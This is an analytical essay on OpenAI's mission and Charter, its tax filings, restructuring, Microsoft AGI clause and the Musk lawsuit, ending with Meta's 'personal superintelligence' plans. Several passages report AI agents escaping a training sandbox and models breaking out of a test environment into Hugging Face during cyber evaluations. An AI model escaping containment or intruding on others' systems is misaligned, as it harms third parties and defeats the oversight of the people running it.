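|---|---|---|
| OpenAI builds safe AGI and everyone benefits | Achieved | Achieved |
| OpenAI builds safe AGI but a few people keep the gains | Half achieved | Failed |
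| Another laboratory builds it with OpenAI's help, and everyone benefits | Half achieved | Achieved |
| Nobody ever builds AGI | Failed | Unclear |

Under the 2018 wording, OpenAI could in principle stop training large models, give its safety research to whoever was ahead and still succeed. OpenAI ruled this out elsewhere in the Charter, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

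OpenAI's case for building AGI at all rests mostly on the Charter's claim that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to address AGI's impact on society. The claim has some merit, because governments listen to the companies with the best models, and safety researchers can study some dangers only in systems they have access to. But a laboratory that stays at the cutting edge also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that it feared a race. In 2015, Altman's answer had been that someone would build AI anyway. That is a reason for a careful group to take part only if the benefit of its care outweighs the harm of any speedup it causes, and the Charter estimates neither.

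### How the Charter defines AGI

OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a draft that Altman sent Musk a week before publication, the definition ended with "economically-valuable creative work". Musk, who had left the board in February, thought the draft sounded fine. Without "creative", the definition covers driving, cleaning and bricklaying as well as writing and design. It therefore includes the physical skills that Hendrycks and colleagues left out of their test. Depending on how much of the economy is physical, a chatbot could excel at every kind of office work without meeting the definition.

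"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that merely makes a worker twice as productive. "Outperform" requires more than matching people. "Most" is ambiguous because work can be counted in several ways. Suppose an economy has 100 office workers who earn $80,000 a year and 150 care workers who earn $40,000. An AI that outperformed all the office workers but none of the care workers would cover 57% of wages but only 40% of workers, so of these two measures, it would be AGI only by wages.

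Changes in prices could also affect whether an AI meets the definition. If machines did all office work for almost nothing, that work would make up a much smaller share of the economy's value, and most of the remaining value would lie in care work. The AI might then stop counting as AGI because it had made office work so cheap. Applying the definition strictly would require fixing the list of jobs and their pay at some date, which OpenAI has not done in the Charter.

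OpenAI has also used a looser definition. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. A model that beat people in every examination but could not complete a week-long project unsupervised might qualify as AGI under this definition but not under the Charter's. The difference matters because the Charter contains a promise that depends on how close someone is to building AGI.

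### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, leaving companies without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

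In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He argued that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, since its duty was to humanity, and should make clear that it would not risk destroying the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Less than three months later, OpenAI included both the duty to humanity and the worry about a race in its Charter, which does not commit it to remaining a non-profit. In a March 2019 draft announcement, which Altman showed to Musk, OpenAI offered to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing.

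OpenAI had promised to hand its AGI project to someone else if several conditions were met. Few companies of any kind have made such a promise, and a company that wants to build AGI could hardly give up more. However, OpenAI controls most of the conditions.

OpenAI judges whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, since the Charter names no other judge. The rival's chance of success is also a matter of opinion. The rival must be ahead as well. Suppose that OpenAI and a competitor each have a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years. The competitor has passed the suggested threshold, but it will not clearly get there "before we do", so OpenAI could keep competing. Yet two evenly matched laboratories are in the kind of race that Brockman had described. The clause works best when one project is so far ahead that the others lose little by giving up. The leader also has to accept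 the help, and competition regulators might object to an agreement between two of the largest firms in a market.

In OpenAI's defence, nobody in 2018 could have known what such a rival would look like, and a precise trigger might have taken effect at the wrong time. If careful rivals believed the promise, it could also do some good without ever being carried out, by reassuring them that they did not have to cut corners to stay ahead of OpenAI.

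In written testimony for a US House hearing on 18 April 2018, Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" (Clark, 2018). He later co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI colleagues. Anthropic describes itself as safety-focused and has frontier models, which makes it an obvious candidate for the kind of project the clause describes, but OpenAI competes with it.

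### The mission line in the tax returns

OpenAI's original non-profit, like other American charities, has to file a tax return every year that briefly describes its mission. According to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), this description has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. Simon Willison, a software developer, extracted the description from each return for 2016 to 2024. His versions match the text of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 and its returns for 2023 and 2024.

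| Tax year | Central aim | Wording on safety | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version, which includes a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 and 2019 | Same | Same | OpenAI drops open sharing and building AI "as part of a larger community" |
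| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI will build the AI itself instead of helping the world to do so |
| 2022 and 2023 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" | Same as 2021, plus "safely" in the central aim | OpenAI adds "safely" |
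| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | OpenAI names AGI and drops everything else, including its freedom from "a need to generate financial return" |

Gioino's Fortune article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), gives a different history. Her transcription runs old and new wording together, so the 2024 entry contains the whole previous statement followed by its replacement. The statement had six wordings, so it changed five times, not six. Gioino also writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but OpenAI used that word in the mission line only for 2022 and 2023. The phrase "safe AI technology" appeared in the line from 2016 to 2023.

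The return for 2024 was the first to name AGI in the mission line, but the term had already appeared elsewhere on the form. In the section on its achievements in 2020, OpenAI described its mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity", while the mission line at the top of the same return still referred to digital intelligence. OpenAI evidently did not keep the mission line up to date, so changes to the line are a poor guide to when OpenAI's purpose changed. From 2021 to 2023, OpenAI told the tax authority that its mission was to build general-purpose AI, several years after it had replaced "build" with "ensure" in the Charter.

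The sequence of changes on openness makes more sense. In January 2016, Sutskever argued privately for less sharing. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Its tax return for that year dropped the sentence about open sharing.

The last change attracted the most criticism. Altman signed the 2024 return in November 2025, shortly after OpenAI restructured its business. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how non-profits answer to the public, noticed that all mention of safety had gone. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The company planned to achieve the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits.

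The new line is taken almost unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 mission, so it gives no new information about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI also still mentioned safety further down the 2024 form, where it wrote of building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity". Ebrahim is more persuasive in his other objection, that boards are hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the charity's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. A regulator would have found it easier to object to a careless product launch under the old wording, in which OpenAI promised to deploy safe technology responsibly, than under a promise about benefits to all of humanity.

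### The statements of 2026

OpenAI set out its aims three more times in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, listed democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. On 8 June, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

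The mission has stayed the same. Altman repeated it in April, and again with Pachocki in June. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in August. But the newer texts leave out parts of the Charter, including its definition of AGI. The Charter uses the term twelve times, while Altman used it only twice in April, once in the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question". Using the term less often does not necessarily mean that OpenAI was losing interest, since Altman also wrote about superintelligence and wanted to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. He did not explain how anyone would recognise truly general AI.

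By June, OpenAI was describing AGI as something a person could have, and one of the plan's three goals is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Under the Charter's definition, that would mean handing out billions of highly autonomous systems, each better than people at most paid work. Yet Altman and Pachocki also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. By "personal AGI" they may mean a very capable assistant. Companies can release such assistants in gradually improving versions, so if that is the meaning, there may be no clear point at which a rival comes close to AGI and OpenAI has to stop competing.

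Another goal is an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. They argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to make fast progress on it. But an automated researcher can also make AI more capable, and Altman and Pachocki expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* described the plan as a move away from fully automated research and left open whether OpenAI's reasons were technical or social.

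Altman has warned against concentrated power over AI since OpenAI's founding. In his draft opening for the 2015 announcement, he wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", and in April 2026 he promised to resist its potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Both times he proposed distributing AI widely, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that he was offering people access to AGI rather than a choice among many competing providers. OpenAI could remain at the centre of such a system and still call it decentralised. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI would control the price, the rules and the accounts of people who reached AGI through it. Altman did write that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone and that these should go through democratic processes. He did not name any such process, but this was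 still an improvement on the committee of five he had proposed in 2015.

Altman left the assist clause out of the April principles. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This goes further than the clause in one respect, because it could apply even when no rival is ahead. But an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and OpenAI could collaborate with a competitor without ceasing to compete. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He did not mention the Charter in that post, so readers could not tell from it whether the 2018 promise still stood.

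In June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In a more specific statement in November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. Their two principles were "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that laboratories demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

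To measure capability they suggested perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". It is a standard score for how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), summed over the N words of a text

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If it gave every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. With a probability of one in two, its perplexity would be 2, so lower is better. The score takes little computation and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words the same way. It is less suitable for comparing AI with people, which is the purpose of the proposed limits. For years, language models have been better than people at guessing the next word, even models that were much worse than people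 at most jobs.

Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Constantin reports that they did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. Downes (2026), whose commentary *People must remain in control of the future* takes its title from the statement, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh on the second principle, because a laboratory that had to prove its safeguards before going further might be unable to proceed. However, a threshold cannot restrict laboratories until someone sets it.

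The proposal addresses the same danger as the assist clause in a different way. In 2018 OpenAI committed to give way to a careful rival, whereas it now wants every laboratory to follow common rules so that the careful ones do not fall behind. Shared rules are easier for any one company to accept, but they require the agreement of competitors who may see no reason to slow down. By its own account, OpenAI unilaterally paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

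## The mission as a legal duty and a contract term

OpenAI itself decided to pause in September 2026. Whether anyone else could have ordered a pause depends on where OpenAI has written down its purpose. A mission in a charity's founding document binds the directors, and a state attorney general can sue them for ignoring it. A commercial contract can make who gets paid depend on whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI has used its mission or the term AGI in both kinds of document, and it has changed its corporate form twice.

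### From a charity to a public benefit corporation

The founders filed OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* in Delaware on 8 December 2015, choosing a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted the corporation's specific purpose in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026 as being to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, OpenAI would seek to make it open source, and the organisation was not to serve anyone's private gain.

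This purpose does not mention AGI. A charity that paid for research on speech recognition and gave the results away would have satisfied it. The familiar wording about AGI and all of humanity is in OpenAI's amended articles of April 2020. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes that wording as the charitable purpose. Even so, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders had adopted the AGI mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise dates that mission to 2015. The current text governs for most purposes, but a donor's rights may depend on what they were told when they gave.

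A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors fail in their duties, so the state attorney general acts for the people the charity is meant to benefit. Delaware's attorney general has this role for OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI because it operates and holds charitable assets there. Members of the public generally cannot sue, even though they are beneficiaries.

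In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which the charity controlled. OpenAI capped what investors could earn and promised to put its mission ahead of their returns. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the charity to the subsidiary. The attorneys general still supervised the charity, and because the charity controlled the subsidiary, they had some authority over the business too.

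The caps allowed investors as a group to receive more than $250 billion before the charity shared in what was left, according to the judge's order. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 with a cap of $20 billion, $2 billion in 2021 with a cap of $12 billion, and $10 billion in 2023 with a cap of $60 billion. The $60 billion cap was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, it would have passed $370 billion by 2034.

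OpenAI proposed a more drastic change in December 2024. A public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, would run the business. The charity would become a minority shareholder and pursue projects in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that only shareholders could then have acted if the corporation disregarded the mission. Delaware had begun a review two months before the proposal, and both attorneys general pressed OpenAI to reconsider. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, and on 28 October it completed the restructuring on those terms.

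| Period | Where the mission stood | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | In the charity's purpose, at first without any mention of AGI | The attorneys general and the charity's directors; possibly a donor, for the terms of a gift |
| 2019 to October 2025 | In the charity's purpose, which OpenAI said its company would put ahead of returns | The same people, with some reach over the company through the charity's control |
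| Since October 2025 | In the purposes of both the charity and the public benefit corporation | The attorneys general, under charity law and their agreements with OpenAI; the charity, by choosing the corporation's directors; shareholders |

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new corporation, while Microsoft held roughly 27%. The charity also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors, whatever percentage of the company it owns. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with votes when it described the charity as having given up 74% of its control.

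The charity gave up its claim on profits above the caps. Suppose the old cap had been $250 billion and the company eventually paid out $1 trillion. The charity would have received $750 billion under the old terms and $260 billion from a 26% stake under the new ones. If the company paid out $200 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the old terms and $52 billion under the new ones. The two arrangements break even at about $338 billion. These figures leave out a small stake the charity reportedly had before 2025 and a warrant for more shares it received in the restructuring. Still, the charity probably does better now if OpenAI is merely very successful, and much worse if AGI produces the kind of fortune the caps were meant to redirect to the public.

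### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and Delaware's statement contain most of the same conditions:

- The corporation must have the same mission as the charity, and the charity appoints its directors and can remove them.
- When they decide matters of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
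- The charity's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the charity's board.
- The corporation must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
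- The charity must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the corporation's mission or control.

The rule on safety decisions is stronger than anything in an ordinary public benefit corporation, where directors can trade the public purpose off against profit. Its reach depends on the meaning of "safety and security". The term clearly includes releasing a dangerous model but may not include lobbying against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the attorneys general had not explicitly covered such cases. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval.

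The charity's control has other weaknesses. Nearly all its directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Other shareholders can remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, although they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The charity's warrant pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year, which gives the charity a financial reason to favour speed. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business.

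Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is some evidence against Weissman. Kolter said that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that it had met no resistance. But the public does not know which models these were or what was wrong with them.

The conditions also revived, at least formally, the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. Delaware required the corporation to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. However, OpenAI did not put the promise in the corporation's certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the corporation legally. An attorney general could accuse OpenAI of breaking its agreement with the state, but would still have to show that a rival met the Charter's criteria.

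A serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in June but advised that stopping it was not required. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was of little use, because the damage happened during testing. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the charity had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, and in September the charity had still not named its second independent director.

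The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under California's memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum gives the attorney general a right to 21 days' notice, not a veto. The charity's board can also decide to give up its Class N shares. To challenge that decision, the attorney general would have to argue under charity law that it betrayed the mission.

### The AGI clause

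Microsoft's investment agreement gave AGI a different legal role by excluding any AGI that OpenAI achieved from Microsoft's commercial rights. In July 2019 OpenAI said it needed money for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the "weird clause" excluding AGI through OpenAI's announcements until it disappeared.

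The clause helped the mission in one way, by letting OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising Microsoft AGI, the technology the charity existed to look after. OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI for the charity to govern, so the charity could in principle have decided that AGI was too dangerous or too important to sell. Companies with an AGI mission have rarely withheld anything so valuable from their main investor.

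Under the clause, though, Microsoft could lose its rights if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could make that decision, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. Even without a declaration, the possibility of one gave OpenAI leverage in any renegotiation.

The Charter's definition would have been hard for a court to apply, because it does not say how to measure "most" economically valuable work. Fortune summarised the public definition as a system that can do most valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a person, which leaves out physical work and requires the system only to match people. In a contract, billions of dollars might have depended on such differences.

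The two companies seem to have looked for something easier to measure. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on an unpublished agreement from the previous year. Willison recounts that, under this agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft's own three profit caps came to $92 billion at the time. The test makes commercial sense because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit for OpenAI to pay Microsoft everything it was due.

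The profit test is a poor definition of AGI. A company might make $100 billion from advertising with a model that could not do an accountant's job. Another might build a system that could do every job but earn very little, because several competitors had similar systems and prices had collapsed. The test is also less exact than it looks, because it reportedly concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so the parties could have disagreed about money that OpenAI had not yet made.

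Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This protected Microsoft from a false claim, but the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. The companies did not name the experts or publish the standard they would apply. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI on its own.

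In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that used neither.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |
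| Cloud services through which OpenAI could offer its models to other companies' software | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |

Willison concluded that the clause was defunct. Under the published terms, the arrival of AGI will not change what Microsoft and OpenAI owe each other.

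A mission can use a vague term because nobody has to decide on a given day whether the company has fulfilled it. OpenAI can work toward beneficial AGI for decades while its staff disagree about what AGI is. A contract that ends a payment at AGI needs a date on which AGI was reached, and the two parties will want different dates. The dates that replaced AGI, 2030 and 2032, are unrelated to the mission, but any court can apply them.

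The charity's loss had mostly happened by then. Not For Private Gain argued that once Microsoft's rights covered AGI, OpenAI could no longer simply keep AGI off the market for humanity's sake. The charity's safety committee can still stop the release of a dangerous model, but it may have no power to stop a safe model that would concentrate wealth in a few hands. That outcome would also mean AGI had failed to benefit everyone.

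### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024 and later added claims against Microsoft. He had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, and he alleged that it had accepted the money as a charity and then become a closed, profit-making business. By April 2026, four of his original 26 claims were still set for trial against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment.

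The charitable trust claim came closest to the mission. If a donor gives money for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he gave on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a non-profit. Neither term is about AGI, so even if Musk had won completely, future courts would have learned little about what it means to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

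In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. According to Fortune (2025), she also indicated she would lean toward blocking the conversion if a trust did exist.

OpenAI then tried to end the case before trial. It argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given up his interest by donating through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. In these accounts, a sponsoring charity legally owns the money and passes it on at the donor's suggestion. The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. She reasoned that California courts allow people with a special interest in a trust to sue, and that a donor has such an interest in the terms of his own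 gift. She had earlier dismissed the claims that Musk brought on the charity's behalf, so he could sue to enforce the terms of his own gifts but not OpenAI's mission in general.

OpenAI also argued that Musk's gifts were for its general purposes and carried no special terms. The judge found enough evidence on both sides for a trial. In September 2017 Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the non-profit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", using "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company. On the other side, Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow".

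The parties then fought over what Musk could win. In January he had asked for more than $100 billion from the OpenAI charity, payable to himself, even though he accused others of looting it. Three weeks before the trial, he asked the court instead to direct the money to the charity, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also wanted the court to supervise OpenAI's compliance with its original commitments indefinitely, including in future product releases. OpenAI (2026) called this a legal ambush and argued that such supervision would displace the attorneys general, who had spent more than a year reviewing the restructuring.

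Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on a separate ground, that Musk had sued too late. A nine-person jury had reached that finding on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but she accepted its finding.

Musk had three years to sue for fraud from when he discovered the deception or should have discovered it. He sued in August 2024, so the claim was in time only if that date was no earlier than August 2021. He said he had learned the full extent of the deception only in 2023, because OpenAI had changed gradually. But Altman had sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had some reason to say he did not know everything, since there is no evidence that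 Altman told him how high the profit caps were or that nearly all the charity's assets had moved. Gradual change of this kind makes a mission hard to defend in court, because a donor who sues at the first step may have little to complain about, and one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late.

The Decoder (2026) reported that the jury answered only the questions about time limits on its verdict form. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had broken its terms. OpenAI won, but the verdict was not a finding that it had kept to its mission. The verdict also does not support Musk's later statement that Altman and Brockman had beyond question enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

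Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that appeals on this ground are very rare because the rule is usually clear. No ruling on an appeal was public by early December 2026. A win for Musk on appeal would most likely lead to further proceedings on his claims, with the question of breach still open.

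### The share offering

On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. The company said it expected the filing to leak and had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). No public version was available by early December, so investors could not yet see how OpenAI would describe the mission or whether it would list the mission as a risk to their investment.

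Under the California memorandum, the charity keeps control for as long as it holds its Class N shares, so a listing would not by itself end that control. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the charity's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would continue after a public offering.

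## From general intelligence to superintelligence: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Safe Superintelligence

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already among the largest companies in the world when they began to talk about AGI or superintelligence. Unlike OpenAI, which had no other business when it took on its mission, they had social networks, office software and warehouses to run. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. All four companies use the term "AGI" or "superintelligence", but they mean different things by these terms.

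### Meta changes its mind about AGI

For about a decade, Meta had one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world but little interest in AGI. Its product teams wanted AI for specific tasks, such as tagging friends in photos, recommending posts and finding fake accounts. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until the summer of 2022, dismissed AGI as "technobabble" that distracted people from concrete problems, according to *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024).

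Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's research division, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), disliked the term AGI because he considered human intelligence specialised rather than general. He thought machines might eventually reach human-level intelligence, but mainly doubted that this would happen soon. In January 2024 he pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and load the dishwasher in one go, while no robot came close. Axios reported that he blamed the robots' lack of intelligence, not their hardware.

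Zuckerberg announced the new goal in an Instagram video on 18 January 2024. "The next generation of services requires building full general intelligence," he said, explaining that good assistants for creators and businesses would need advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory. Meta therefore took up general intelligence as a means to better products, whereas DeepMind's founders had started with the aim of general intelligence and later found uses for their research at Google.

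Zuckerberg also combined FAIR with GenAI, a product group that Meta had set up the year before. He said Meta would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year and, counting its other chips, the computing power of 600,000 H100s. Industry analysts estimated that Meta had received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and three times as many as any other customer. Unlike Microsoft, Meta had no cloud customers to share its chips with. Kahn thought Zuckerberg announced Meta's chip count partly to attract researchers.

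In defining general intelligence, Zuckerberg cared most about breadth. In 2024 he treated superintelligence as one possible meaning of the term, telling The Verge that people could "quibble" about whether it meant human-level intelligence, "human-plus" or "some far-future super intelligence".

### What Meta means by personal superintelligence

In the summer of 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg set out the new goal on 30 July in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly, and that "Meta's vision is to bring personal superintelligence to everyone". Others in the industry, he said, wanted instead to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating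 all valuable work, leaving humanity to "live on a dole of its output". LeCun left Meta at the end of the year to start his own company.

In that letter and in a much longer one of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence except to call it "beyond human capacity". His examples are more informative. He says everyone will have an agent that works around the clock on their health, career and finances, and a tutor with "a PhD in every subject". His own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. In an October interview for Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, he said his favourite use of Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August, was as a martial arts coach. Cameras film him sparring, and Muse has to process the video and correct his balance within the one-minute break between rounds. This is impressive for software, but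 a good human coach can also do it.

The products also look much like those of 2024. In both 2024 and 2025, Zuckerberg described personal assistants that would see and hear through smart glasses. Judging by what Meta sells or plans to sell, personal superintelligence is mostly a new name for the assistants that general intelligence was supposed to make possible, though the political argument about who should control them is new.

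Zuckerberg illustrates the argument with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today. PPC Land, a news site about marketing, pointed out that he skips the possibility that everyone has access but some people have much more of it. Meta's own plan makes this likely, because it offers a free version to everyone and sells extra computing power by auction. A company with a large legal budget could buy far more computing power for its lawyer than a tenant could. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, as calling Meta's path "one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asking for controllable AI tools instead.

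Besides personal superintelligence, Meta is planning for AI systems that Zuckerberg expects to improve themselves without human direction. He thinks any laboratory that refuses to give such a system a substantial share of its computing power will fall behind. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It would need only 1% of the world's computing power to overtake everyone else combined, since 1 × 100 is more than the remaining 99.

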